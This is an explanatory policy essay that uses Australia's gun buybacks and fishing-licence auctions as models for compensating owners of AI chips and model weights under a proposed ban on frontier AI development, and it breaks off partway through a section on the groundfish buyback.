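# Government buybacks as models for compensating owners of banned AI chips and models

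## What a buyback is and what an AI ban would have to buy

In a buyback, a government pays owners to surrender, retire or stop using something it wants out of use. Guns are the best-known case, but governments have also bought fishing licences, farm quotas, old cars and whole livestock farms. Officials more often call the purchase of a legal right or an entire business a buyout, but it works the same way.

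In a buyback, the government pays owners to give something up, whereas a fine takes money from an owner who keeps it. A subsidy usually pays people to do more of something, such as putting up solar panels, while a buyback should leave fewer of the things in use. Under a ban without compensation, whoever owned the thing when the law changed bears the loss. Governments often combine these tools. They may outlaw an object, pay for the ones people already hold, and prosecute anyone who keeps one after a deadline. They may also leave the object legal and make an offer that owners can refuse.

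In some countries, the law may require a government to pay when it takes private property or makes it useless. Governments also pay when no court would force them to, because owners who expect a fair price have less reason to fight the measure or hide the property it covers.

Four programmes show how this has worked in practice:

- Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. The buyback ran into 1997 and paid private owners as well as dealers who held stock.
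- Since at least the 1970s, governments in North America, Europe and Australia have shrunk overcrowded fishing fleets by buying back licences, and sometimes the boats too. The money went to licence holders, who in most programmes could choose whether to sell.
- In 2004 the United States ended its tobacco quota system, which since the 1930s had limited how much leaf each farm could market. It paid both the people who owned quotas and the farmers who grew tobacco under them, who were often not the same people.
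- The Netherlands had already legislated to end mink farming by 2024 when coronavirus outbreaks on the farms prompted it, in 2020, to bring the closing date forward to early 2021. It paid the mink farmers who had to close early.

These governments bought different kinds of things. Australia bought objects, the fishing and tobacco programmes mainly bought permissions, and the Dutch payments in effect covered the years of farming that the earlier law would still have allowed. A ban on frontier AI development, meaning work on models at or near the highest capability yet reached, could involve all of these at once, because an AI company's property includes machines, files, contracts and prospects.

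### Chips, training and weights

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, stored in a file like any other data. To answer a question, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications, and turns the result back into text.

Training sets the weights. The computer starts with nearly random values and has the model guess the next word in a passage. It measures how far off the guess was and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over a vast quantity of text. Further rounds of training, known as post-training, turn the resulting word-predictor into a model that follows instructions or works through problems.

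An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, usually installed in a data centre. It performs many more multiplications at once than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI work. Researchers usually add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

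Large numbers of chips matter because training takes so many operations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculated how long different sets of chips would need for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Sixteen H100s would take roughly two years, while a data centre with 100,000 of them would take less than three hours.

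The design of a buyback depends mostly on whether it covers chips or model weights. A chip is a single physical object, so an owner who hands it over no longer has it. Weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. A large model has between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, and at one or two bytes each, the file fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Its developer may hold backups, a cloud company may hold another copy to serve customers, and if the developer has published the weights, strangers around the world may have them too. A government that buys one copy gains little unless the others are deleted, and nobody can prove that they have been. A government that pays for weights is therefore mostly buying a promise to delete the known copies and not to use any that remain.

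Controlling chips somewhat limits how a hidden copy of a model can be used, because the weights need hardware to run. But running a finished model takes far less hardware than training a new one, so chip controls restrict the use of existing models much less than the training of new ones.

### What a ban could touch

A ban might come into force when a company is halfway through training a new model. The chips would still work and could still run older models or do scientific calculations, so their owner's loss depends on what the ban continues to allow. Somebody also paid for the data centre's power connection, cooling plant and fast networking with AI in mind. Three different companies may use the chips, own the chips and own the building, so a scheme that pays "the owner" must specify which one.

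Other chips have not yet reached a data centre. Nvidia, server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, and the distributors they supply hold finished stock, as Australian gun dealers did in 1996. A strict ban would immediately remove many of these companies' customers.

The company's models are harder to classify. If it has kept its weights private, it earns money by selling access to them, and a ban on their use would end that income. If it has published them, it no longer has exclusive control to sell. The unfinished training run is even harder to classify, because it has produced only half-trained weights, with little lawful use under the ban, and a bill for weeks or months of chip time and electricity. A government would gain almost nothing by taking the weights, although the company could easily document what it spent.

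Expected profits are probably the largest item and certainly the least tangible. Investors value leading AI developers far more for what future models might earn than for their equipment. Paying for those expected profits would be loss-based compensation, which covers the income an owner loses because of a government measure rather than the price of the asset. Once a government accepts such claims, it will also face them from chip designers, chip factories and electricity suppliers, which were counting on income from models that nobody may now train.

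Researchers own none of these assets, but they could lose their work under a ban, which also aims to keep their skills out of use. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for offering researchers incentives as well as threatening them with penalties.

### Proposals so far

No government appears to have banned frontier AI development as of early December 2026. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bills aimed at superintelligence, AI far more capable than people (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers urged support for a bill from the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

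The American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Its definition of superintelligence is broader than usual because it includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new regulator is running and has set clear rules. The regulator would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which ordinarily means forced dissolution. The summary contains no provision for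 paying owners. Such a pause would leave most chips and weights where they are, so owners would mainly lose time, which puts them closer to the Dutch mink farmers than to Australian gun owners.

Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation, relies on registration. In the scenario, set out in *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. The blog's *Introducing Plan A* adds that makers would ship chips only to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and officials would trace the rest through the makers' customer records. After 2030,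 companies would stop training new open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but nobody would hunt for the old ones. The blog describes no purchases. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, it guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, and governments do not normally compensate an industry for a burden of that size.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, goes further and covers property more fully. Under it, states in a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They would also forbid post-training above 10²³ operations on models that predate the agreement. To make these limits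 enforceable, each state would have 120 days to find every set of chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft likens such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university lab, so the rule would affect universities and small firms as well as large companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold might later have to fall, perhaps to eight.

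Owners who crossed the threshold would keep title to their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, and go on running existing models with inspectors on site. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger facility, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. But if inspectors could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. The owner would still hold legal title to the idle chips, but that title might be worth little.

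Compensation comes up twice in the draft. In a note on how the United States might carry out the consolidation, Scher and colleagues mention the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays for it. They discuss payment more fully in an appendix on methods for locating chips, mainly as a way to bring small holdings into the open and only incidentally as a remedy for loss. They suggest that governments could buy chips and place them in monitored facilities, or leave them with their owners and offer inducements such as subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody secretly repairs and reuses them. Scher and colleagues rate these programmes as very useful for the domestic round-up of clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful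 at around 1,000, but give them no role in rounding up larger ones.

Scher and colleagues propose no payment for model weights. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people using these models, because many were openly released, so they propose only to block large modifications.

A government that bought chips would have to decide what to do with them. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a set of policy ideas for the US Congress, suggests building a public cloud service from stranded data centres. That proposal responds to a financial crash rather than a ban, but the hardware would be much the same.

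Scher and colleagues also considered having states destroy their chips. A country that broke the agreement would then have to rebuild its supply before it could train anything dangerous, which would give others time to intervene. They decided this gain was not clearly worth the loss of useful applications. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher, argues instead for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, in the newsletter post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. Krueger expects that if the hardware stays in circulation while dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, governments will drift towards mass surveillance to control it.

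Krueger's proposal comes closest to a buyback in the full sense. He suggests government buyouts to compensate the companies involved, and buybacks for people who hand over chips the authorities have not accounted for, perhaps at a large mark-up. The buyouts could become very broad, because the companies he names include TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which builds the machines TSMC depends on. Both also serve the market for phones and laptops, so a buyer would have to separate the AI part of each business from the rest. An American scheme that covered them would also be paying foreign shareholders. Krueger discusses payment in only one sentence. The MIRI draft mentions what H100s cost in 2025, but neither it nor Krueger's post proposes a price for chips, sets a date for valuing them or estimates the total bill.

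## Compulsory surrender at listed prices in Australia

In 1996 Australia's governments had about four months to settle the questions that the AI proposals leave open. They chose compulsory surrender, under which owners had to hand in banned guns by a set date or face penalties, whether or not they accepted the payment. *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), by the Australian National Audit Office, is the most detailed account of how officials ran the scheme. The office's auditors did their fieldwork while owners were still handing in guns.

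### From the ban to the deadline

On 10 May 1996, twelve days after the Port Arthur massacre, federal, state and territory police ministers agreed on the ban. (A semi-automatic, or self-loading, gun readies the next round by itself after each shot, while a pump-action gun needs the shooter to work a slide under the barrel.) The ministers had discussed most of the same controls in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without agreeing on them. They now banned more types of gun than the federal government had proposed, but left out handguns, which the states already regulated tightly.

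In Australia the states make gun law and the federal government controls imports. Each state therefore had to pass its own ban and collect the guns, while the federal government stopped imports of the banned guns, issued common guidelines and paid for the scheme. *Australia*, Reuter and Mouzos's book chapter on the scheme and the five years after it, points out that nearly all new guns in the country came from abroad. Once imports stopped, owners could not easily replace a banned gun with a similar one. Farmers and professional pest controllers could still apply to keep some lower-capacity models for their work.

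Most states had about four months to change their laws, train police and set up collection points before they opened the scheme on 1 October 1996. Victoria started in mid-August. The federal government published its prices on 5 August. People in the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), the territory around Canberra, had already handed in about 1,000 newly banned guns between mid-May and early August. The police stored the guns and processed them in September, once they had a price list.

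In most of the country, owners then had until 30 September 1997 to surrender their guns. South Australia planned to stop paying at the end of 1996, but continued for two more months at the federal government's request to buy unregistered guns.

Officials also had to ensure that surrendered guns did not go back into circulation. Tasmania had the strictest controls. Staff from the state Auditor-General's office checked the guns against their receipts, locked them in containers that nobody else could open, and watched the destruction. In the ACT, an anonymous informant alleged that someone had resold a surrendered gun. The Australian National Audit Office checked about 3,350 of the territory's records and found 76 without clear evidence that the gun had been sent for disposal. It eventually accounted for all 76 and found no fraud.

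Owners who kept a banned gun after the deadline faced heavy penalties. New South Wales (NSW), the most populous state, set maximum prison terms of 14 years for possessing a banned gun and 20 years for selling one. Sentences for a lesser offence suggest that courts were seldom so severe. Reuter and Mouzos cite a study of 284 people whose main conviction was for having a gun without a licence, an offence that carried up to two years in prison. Only 11 of them went to prison, and most paid a fine, on average A$439. States also held further amnesties. During one that lasted four months in 2001, NSW owners handed in 5,772 guns without payment and registered 72,000 others. A holdout (an owner who refuses to sell, or who waits in order to get a higher price) was therefore more likely to lose the compensation than to go to prison.

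### One price list for the whole country

The ministers wanted a single national price schedule, a published list of what the government would pay for each type and condition of gun, so that owners would not take their guns to whichever state paid most. A working group that included a commercial gun importer, government valuers and police drew up values for about 340 new and used guns. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the group took these values from advertisements in every gun magazine then available in Australia, importers' and wholesalers' recommended prices for new guns, and conversations with leading retailers.

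The NSW Government's *Firearms (Compensation) Regulation 1996* put the list into law. It sets prices by make and model, often with separate prices for used and new guns. Owners received A$200 for a used Ruger 10/22, a small-calibre rifle, and A$260 for a new one. They received A$400 for a used Remington 870 Express, a pump-action shotgun, and A$589 for a new one. Some old small-calibre rifles were listed at less than A$100 and some military-style rifles at more than A$5,000.

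The listed prices were those of 1 March 1996, eight weeks before the massacre. This was the scheme's reference date, the date whose prices or holdings decide what the government pays. Once the ban was in force, a banned gun had hardly any lawful buyer except the government, so its current market price would have been a poor measure of its value, and sellers could have tried to push that price up. NSW used a later date for holdings. Anyone who had acquired a gun before 1 October 1996 could claim, even if they got it after the announcement, but only at the March price.

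An approved valuer priced guns that weren't on the list. For listed non-military guns worth A$2,500 or more, owners who disliked the listed price could pay for a valuation, but they had to accept the result even if it was lower. That gave them little reason to appeal unless they had good evidence that the listed price was wrong. They could also leave such a gun with a dealer for sale overseas, but had to surrender it before the deadline if it didn't sell. Exports suited a government that only wanted the guns out of Australia, but AI chips sold abroad could still be used to train the models that a ban aims to stop.

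Dealers received the full retail price they had been charging on 1 March 1996, if they could prove it with an invoice or similar document. This was generous, because a retail price includes profit the dealer had not yet earned, but the Australian National Audit Office considered it reasonable because it let governments take stock off sale without waiting for the price list. The NSW Auditor-General found that nobody independently confirmed the prices dealers claimed, and the Northern Territory Auditor-General found that some remote dealers had no published prices to check their claims against.

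The price list was not entirely uniform across the country. State officials suggested about 200 more models, but there was no clear procedure for adding them everywhere at the same time. Tasmania wrote its own price list for machine guns. Victoria considered two of the national prices too low and paid more, at an extra cost of at most A$12,000. The auditors regarded these lapses as minor for most guns.

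Owners seem to have been fairly content with their compensation. The Sporting Shooters' Association surveyed its members through its magazine and gave the auditors a sample of about 2,150 replies. Roughly two-thirds of those who expressed an opinion were satisfied with what they had received for their guns. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but members of a shooters' association would probably not be biased in the scheme's favour.

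### What it cost and who paid

By the end of the scheme, owners had surrendered about 640,000 guns and received about A$304 million, or roughly A$475 a gun. The federal government gave the states about another A$57 million, or about A$90 a gun, to run the scheme. This paid for staff, computers, storage, mobile collection in rural areas and destroying the guns. A national publicity campaign cost another A$4 million.

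To raise the money, Parliament increased the Medicare levy, a charge on taxable income that helps fund public health care, by 0.2 percentage points for the 1996–97 tax year only. The Tax Office expected this to bring in about A$490 million. The government had set a budget of around A$500 million without involving the department that ran the buyback. The sum was more than enough to compensate gun owners, although dealers' claims for lost business were still unsettled when the auditors reported. The prime minister had also said that if compensation exceeded the revenue from the levy, the federal government would pay only two-thirds of the excess.

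A table in Reuter and Mouzos lists payments to owners by state as of August 2001. The printed total is A$359.6 million, but the rows add up to about A$325 million. The lower figure is probably correct, because the chapter's text gives total public spending as about A$320 million and the cost per gun as about A$500.

### Claims that nobody had planned for

The Australian National Audit Office found no sign that federal officials had carried out a formal risk assessment, and owners soon brought in weapons that the planners had not expected to buy. States had banned machine guns and similar weapons before 1996, but some people had kept theirs illegally. In June 1996 the ACT government asked for the draft guidelines to make clear that owners could claim even for guns they had held illegally, but officials did not change the wording. The Parliament of Australia's *National Firearms Program Implementation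 Act 1996* allowed the federal government to refund state payments only for self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns.

When states asked what to do about the other weapons, the federal coordinating office told them it would refund payments for all prohibited firearms. It had neither a minister's approval nor legal authority for this. Most states then paid for machine guns, and Queensland also bought rocket launchers, grenade launchers and obsolete aircraft cannon. South Australia and Western Australia refused to pay for anything that had been illegal before the 1996 ban.

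The Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for 22 Second World War aircraft cannon (the auditors also give 23). Queensland had paid about A$2,500 each for the same type. The territory reported its purchase by fax, but the federal office mislaid the fax. News reports about the cannon eventually led officials to check the law, and in June 1997 they withdrew the promise of refunds. The auditors estimated that at least A$7.5 million had been spent on weapons and parts that the Act did not cover. On 2 October 1997, two days after the scheme ended, Parliament passed a second Act to legalise the refunds.

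These payments were only about 2.5 percent of what owners received, and some of the money may have been well spent. Victoria's justice department considered it in the public interest to pay A$882,000 to get 247 already illegal guns off the streets. But the payments rewarded people who had broken earlier laws, while South Australia and Western Australia collected some of the same kinds of weapon without paying. A government buying back AI chips would also have to decide whether to pay for chips that their holders had smuggled past export controls.

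Spare parts also caused trouble, because the guidelines offered dealers the March 1996 selling price with no provision for very large quantities. Tasmanian officials reported that one dealer was claiming about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts, and the dealer received the money. Federal and state officials afterwards agreed to pay full value only for "commercial quantities" and scrap value for the rest. The federal department could not tell the auditors how much the large parts claims had cost in total.

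Dealers could also claim compensation for the trade they would lose. Unlike guns, future profits had no catalogue prices to start from. The initial guidelines offered only broad principles, which neither dealers nor state officials knew how to apply. The ministers approved a formula on 16 July 1997, less than eleven weeks before the deadline. By the end of the scheme, dealers had lodged 480 claims and officials had processed hardly any. The auditors found no evidence that anyone had tried to estimate this liability in advance.

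### How many of the banned guns came in

The compliance rate is the share of banned items that owners surrendered, altered or kept under an exemption. Australia could not calculate it, because some states had no gun register and nobody knew how many banned guns there were. State officials' estimates, some of them admittedly shaky, added up to about 1.5 million. By that count, owners surrendered only 43 percent. A telephone survey in July 1996 suggested that at least 467,000 people owned a banned gun, but the department thought the answers unreliable because many people did not yet understand the new law.

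The department therefore set no target. The Australian National Audit Office concluded that this made the scheme's effectiveness hard to assess, and thought a properly designed survey would have given a better starting estimate. States also did not have to count surrendered guns by category, so the national total mixed newly banned guns with machine guns that had been illegal for years.

Reuter and Mouzos report estimates that owners surrendered between 40 and 80 percent of the banned guns, depending on how many are thought to have existed in June 1996. The share probably varied by state. Tasmanian police thought that owners there had surrendered 90 percent. In New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby was stronger, it may have been only half.

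Registration records allow a firmer estimate of the surrender rate for the guns they cover. Victoria had 220,000 registered guns of the newly banned types. Its residents handed in about 210,000 banned guns, a fifth of them unregistered, so they surrendered about 168,000 registered guns, or 76 percent of those on the register. Reuter and Mouzos give the rate as about 70 percent, somewhat lower than their own numbers imply. Some of the registered guns not handed in may have belonged to farmers and others who qualified for an exemption.

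The ACT did better. Of the roughly 3,800 banned guns on its register, only 144, belonging to 137 people, were still outstanding at the end. But the territory took in 5,380 guns in total, so even this good register had left out at least 1,700 of them, nearly a third.

A register can also overstate how many guns people own. In a comment printed with the chapter by Reuter and Mouzos, Jim Leitzel writes that after Britain banned handguns in 1997, the government collected some 25,000 fewer than it had expected, although police believed that nearly all licensed owners had complied. Part of the gap arose because the records showed how many guns people had permission to own, including some they had never bought.

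Surveys of owners are weaker evidence. In mid-1997 researchers estimated that about 650,000 Australians had owned a banned gun when the scheme began and that 27 percent of them still had one. But the same survey put the number of adults who said they had disposed of a gun because of the new law at about 500,000, when the official count of surrendered guns was only about 450,000. Some may have sold guns or handed in types that the law still allowed. Others may have given the answer that seemed respectable.

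### Low-risk guns and the effect on deaths

Reuter and Mouzos argue that the scheme bought guns that posed little risk. Criminals had seldom used the banned types. Even preventing half of all killings with rifles and shotguns would have lowered the homicide rate by only about 5 percent. In Victoria, the only state with a breakdown, nearly half the surrendered guns were small-calibre rifles, and almost all the rest were shotguns. Most gun-owning households had more than one gun, and many still had guns after the buyback as a result.

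A buyback can also act as a guaranteed price, according to an argument about American cities that repeatedly run small buybacks. Someone considering buying a gun there can expect a minimum resale value if the city holds another round, which makes the purchase less risky. A thief can also sell to the programme more quickly and safely than on the black market. Australia largely avoided the problem by stopping imports, paying March prices and closing the programme after a year. The payments for machine guns were an exception, since they gave an unexpected resale value to weapons that nobody could lawfully sell.

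The buyback's effect on deaths, if any, is hard to separate from that of other reforms. Australia introduced national licensing and registration, stricter storage rules and a 28-day waiting period at about the same time. In the five years after the ban, homicides continued their earlier slow decline, and the share committed with guns fell more sharply. Gun suicides also kept falling, but Reuter and Mouzos saw no break in the trend around 1996, and the overall suicide rate did not fall.

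New Zealand, which did not ban such guns until 2019, is a rough comparison. Its total number of homicides did not fall over the same period, which Reuter and Mouzos consider weak evidence that the Australian reforms worked. But the share of homicides committed with guns fell in New Zealand too, so Australia might have seen some of that change without a ban.

The ban's main purpose was to prevent another Port Arthur, and there were no mass shootings in the next five years. There had been mass shootings in four of the six years before the massacre. If the chance of one in any year had stayed at two-thirds, the chance of five years in a row without one would have been one-third to the fifth power, or about 0.4 percent. In another comment on the chapter, Anne Morrison Piehl miscalculates this chance as 13.5 percent and concludes that the five quiet years could easily have been luck. The corrected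 figure is still uncertain, because six years is a short period from which to estimate the underlying rate, and the calculation cannot separate the effect of the buyback from that of the other reforms.

The NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW*, a guide to the state's current programme, uses later evidence covering a longer period. It cites 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the following decade. It also links the reforms to faster declines in gun deaths, especially suicides, which conflicts with Reuter and Mouzos's findings from earlier data. The guide notes that many factors can influence these outcomes.

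Leitzel adds that compensation may be worth its cost even if it prevents no additional deaths, because it makes a good ban easier to pass.

### New South Wales in 2026

On 14 December 2025, a mass shooting at a Jewish festival at Sydney's Bondi Beach killed 15 people, making it Australia's deadliest since Port Arthur. By then Australians owned about 4.1 million registered guns, more than before the 1996 reforms, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws*. The 1996 ban restricted certain types of gun but did not stop licensed owners from buying more of the types that remained legal.

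The new NSW law, which the state parliament passed ten days after the attack, limits recreational hunters to four guns each and generally limits farmers, target shooters and some professional users to ten. It also reclassifies some types of gun and restricts licences to Australian citizens, with exceptions. The state government estimates that the limits and reclassifications affect up to 274,000 guns, about 24 percent of those on its register, and some 50,000 licence holders. These figures come from the Prime Minister of Australia's media release announcing the scheme, *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*.

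NSW opened its buyback on 2 November 2026 and plans to run it for 12 months. In place of hundreds of prices by model, it has seven flat ones:

| Type of gun | Payment |
|---|---|
| Revolver | A$1,000 |
| Semi-automatic handgun | A$850 |
| Double-barrelled shotgun | A$850 |
| Single-barrelled shotgun | A$650 |
| Rimfire rifle | A$600 |
| Centrefire rifle | A$1,000 |
| Air rifle | A$450 |

From early 2027, owners of guns worth A$3,000 or more will be able to pay for a valuation and receive up to A$10,000. This leaves a gap that the 1996 list did not have. The owner of a centrefire rifle worth A$2,900 will get only A$1,000. Spina-Matthews reported in *NSW gun buyback could leave gun owners thousands out of pocket* that farmers have complained they could lose thousands of dollars. The gap should matter less to people who are over the numerical limit, because they can choose which guns to give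 up and will presumably start with the cheapest. It is worse for someone who loses a particular gun through reclassification, or all of them through the citizenship rule.

Western Australia had tried a compromise in a voluntary buyback that ran in six rounds from 2024 to early 2026. Under the WA Government's *Voluntary Buyback Scheme*, owners received A$1,000 for a revolver they had first licensed in the state within the past six years, and A$560 for any other revolver. Officials could apply this rule using the register, without inspecting each gun. Owners and dealers surrendered 83,764 guns, according to the WA Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered*.

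NSW has avoided one mistake of 1996 by excluding unlicensed guns, whose holders may be able to use a separate amnesty. It has also replaced claims for lost business with grants of up to A$25,000 for eligible dealers. The grants are much simpler to administer than claims. However, dealers' sales had already dropped from about 5,000 guns a month to 2,000 by February and March 2026, according to Sporting Shooter magazine's *NSW Firearms Registry data reveals for full horror of Minns’ gun laws*, and the grants became available only in November.

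*Gun buyback starts before rules are set* (Crosby, 2026) reported that the buyback began before NSW had finished the rules on who could keep extra guns. The new limits were still not in force in mid-November, according to the NSW Government, so for now an owner can lawfully keep a surplus gun and wait. Owners also have reason to wait because the reforms may be scaled back or repealed. In September the state opposition proposed halting the buyback and reviewing the restrictions, according to The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026), and a bill in the federal Senate would repeal the federal part of the reforms.

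By August 2026, Queensland, Victoria and the Northern Territory had rejected the national buyback or ruled out funding it, and South Australia and Tasmania had stalled over money, the New England Times (2026) reported. In 1996 the federal government paid all of the states' running costs and refunded what they paid to owners, but this time it offered NSW half. The ACT held out for better terms and got 75 percent, plus the full cost of destroying the guns, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026). Without a national scheme, an owner in NSW who dislikes the listed price may be able to sell a surplus gun to a licensed buyer in another state, which removes it from NSW but not from Australia.

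The old objection that buybacks collect low-risk guns has also returned. Yasmin Catley, the NSW police minister, told a radio presenter that she believed none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime, as Perez reported in *None of them* (2026). The state government responds that legally owned guns can be stolen. On average, people in NSW report more than one legally owned gun stolen every day, and Australia's criminal intelligence agency considers such thefts the main source of guns for the illegal market.

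In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together these make up about 4 percent of the 274,000 guns that the new rules could affect. To collect them all within a year, police would need to take in nearly 23,000 a month. Collection began at only six police stations, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026), and owners in several inland towns cannot hand in guns locally until January 2027.

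## Voluntary auctions of fishing licences

Australia made gun owners surrender their weapons at prices it had set. Fishing buybacks are usually voluntary, so owners may lawfully keep their licence or boat if they refuse the offer. Many also let owners name their price.

Governments buy fishing licences and boats because the fleet is too large for the fish stock. A skipper who catches less mostly leaves more fish for rivals. Even where a regulator caps the total catch, each owner has a reason to install a bigger engine or better equipment to take a larger share before the others do. This is known as the race to fish, and it leaves the fleet with much more capacity than the catch requires. A smaller fleet could land the same catch at lower cost, and regulators could protect the stock more easily.

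### How a reverse auction works

In a reverse auction, owners state the price at which they would sell, and the government accepts the best offers until it reaches its budget or target. Before the auction starts, the government needs a register of boats and licences to establish who may bid. It also needs a limit on new licences, because otherwise newcomers will replace the boats it buys. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a survey of programmes around the world, treats both as preconditions.

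The agency in charge then publishes an invitation that sets out who can bid, the deadline, and how it will rank the bids. Owners send in sealed offers, which some programmes make irrevocable to discourage speculative bids. The agency ranks the offers and works down the list until the money runs out, usually paying each successful bidder their asking price. It then cancels the licences. If it has also bought the boats, it has them scrapped or bars them from fishing.

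Owners who are paid their own asking price have a reason to ask for more than the least they would accept. Competition limits this, because the agency is more likely to buy from someone else if they ask for more.

The ranking rule decides what the government gets for its money. Suppose it has $800,000 and three owners bid:

| Boat | Asking price | Yearly catch | Price per dollar of catch |
|---|---|---|---|
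| A | $300,000 | $600,000 | $0.50 |
| B | $200,000 | $100,000 | $2.00 |
| C | $500,000 | $800,000 | $0.63 |

If the government takes the lowest asking prices, it buys B and A for $500,000, cannot afford C, and removes $700,000 of yearly catch. If it ranks the boats by price per dollar of catch, B comes last despite having the lowest price, so the government buys A and C, spends the whole budget, and removes $1.4 million of yearly catch.

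Some programmes have ranked bids by a physical measure such as tonnage. This is easy to check, but an idle boat scores as well as a busy one of the same size, so the owners who fish least can win by making the lowest bids. Past catch is a better guide to a boat's future catch. When Virginia bought crab licences in 2009, it divided each bid by the number of crab pots (traps) the licence allowed and by the average number of days a year its holder had reported a catch, according to *To Bid or Not to Bid*, DePiper's 2012 dissertation on the Virginia and Maryland programmes. Texas calculated a value for each shrimp licence and bought first from the owners who asked for the least relative to that value.

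### The Pacific groundfish buyback

Groundfish are species such as sole, rockfish and sablefish that live on or near the seabed. In 2000 the US government declared the groundfish fishery off California, Oregon and Washington a disaster because stocks had collapsed and fishermen were in financial trouble. In 2003 Congress authorised $46 million to buy out trawlers, which catch these fish by towing nets.

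NOAA Fisheries, the federal fisheries agency, invited bids on 18 July 2003 and closed the auction six weeks later, on 29 August. It compared each asking price with the boat's average yearly revenue from groundfish, crab and shrimp in its best three years between 1998 and 2001. These years served as a reference date, so owners could not make their bids more competitive by fishing harder in 2003. Of the 108 owners who bid, 91 succeeded.

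The industry then voted on the result, knowing which boats would go and how much it would have to repay. More than 85 percent of the votes were in favour. By 4 December all 91 boats had left the fishery and could no longer fish commercially anywhere. The government had paid $45.7 million for the boats and 239 permits, or about $500,000 a boat. The purchase removed over a third of the trawl fleet's capacity, and the retired boats had earned 40 percent of the fleet's revenue in 2002.

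At the same time, regulators announced that they planned to divide the catch into individual quotas, and that only catches up to 2003 would count towards anyone's share. Owners who stayed therefore had no reason to race for a bigger catch record. When the quota system began in 2011, they also received the shares that would have gone to the retired boats.

### Repaying the loan

Taxpayers contributed $10 million of the cost. The government lent the industry the other $36 million for 30 years at 6.97 percent interest. Groundfish trawlers owed $28.4 million of this, which they were to repay through a 5 percent fee on the value of their landings. Crab and shrimp fishermen owed the rest, because many of the retired boats had fished for those species too. They paid off their loans between 2012 and 2017, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*.

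The groundfish debt grew at first because the government did not start collecting fees until September 2005, by which time about $4.2 million in interest had built up. For the next five years, the fees covered little more than the interest. Holland, Steiner and Warlick calculated in *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (2017) that the trawlers still owed over $32.5 million in 2011, more than they had borrowed.

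Many fishermen said they could not afford the fee, and in December 2014 Congress authorised a refinancing. The plan in the Federal Register (2015) offered a new 45-year term, a lower interest rate and a maximum fee of 3 percent. It depended on a vote by permit holders and on Congress providing about $10 million to cover the Treasury's lost income. The refinancing apparently never went ahead. NOAA Fisheries' *Fishing Capacity Reduction Program for the Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2019) shows that in December 2019 the agency was still calculating the fee from the original 30-year term.

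Congress instead provided for a direct $5.9 million cut to the principal, which NOAA Fisheries completed in August 2020. The fee fell to 3.5 percent that year and to 2.25 percent in January 2025. According to Mongabay's *25 years after disaster declaration, major U.S. fishery makes a comeback* (2026), the industry should finish paying by 2028, about five years early. Repaying this kind of loan requires an industry that keeps earning money, and a ban on frontier AI might not leave one.

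### Who gained from it

The fish stocks have largely recovered, but the buyback was only one of the causes. Regulators also cut the quotas for ten overfished species almost to zero and closed nearly 52,000 square kilometres of sea to groundfish trawlers. The buyback's effect on the remaining boats' income is easier to isolate.

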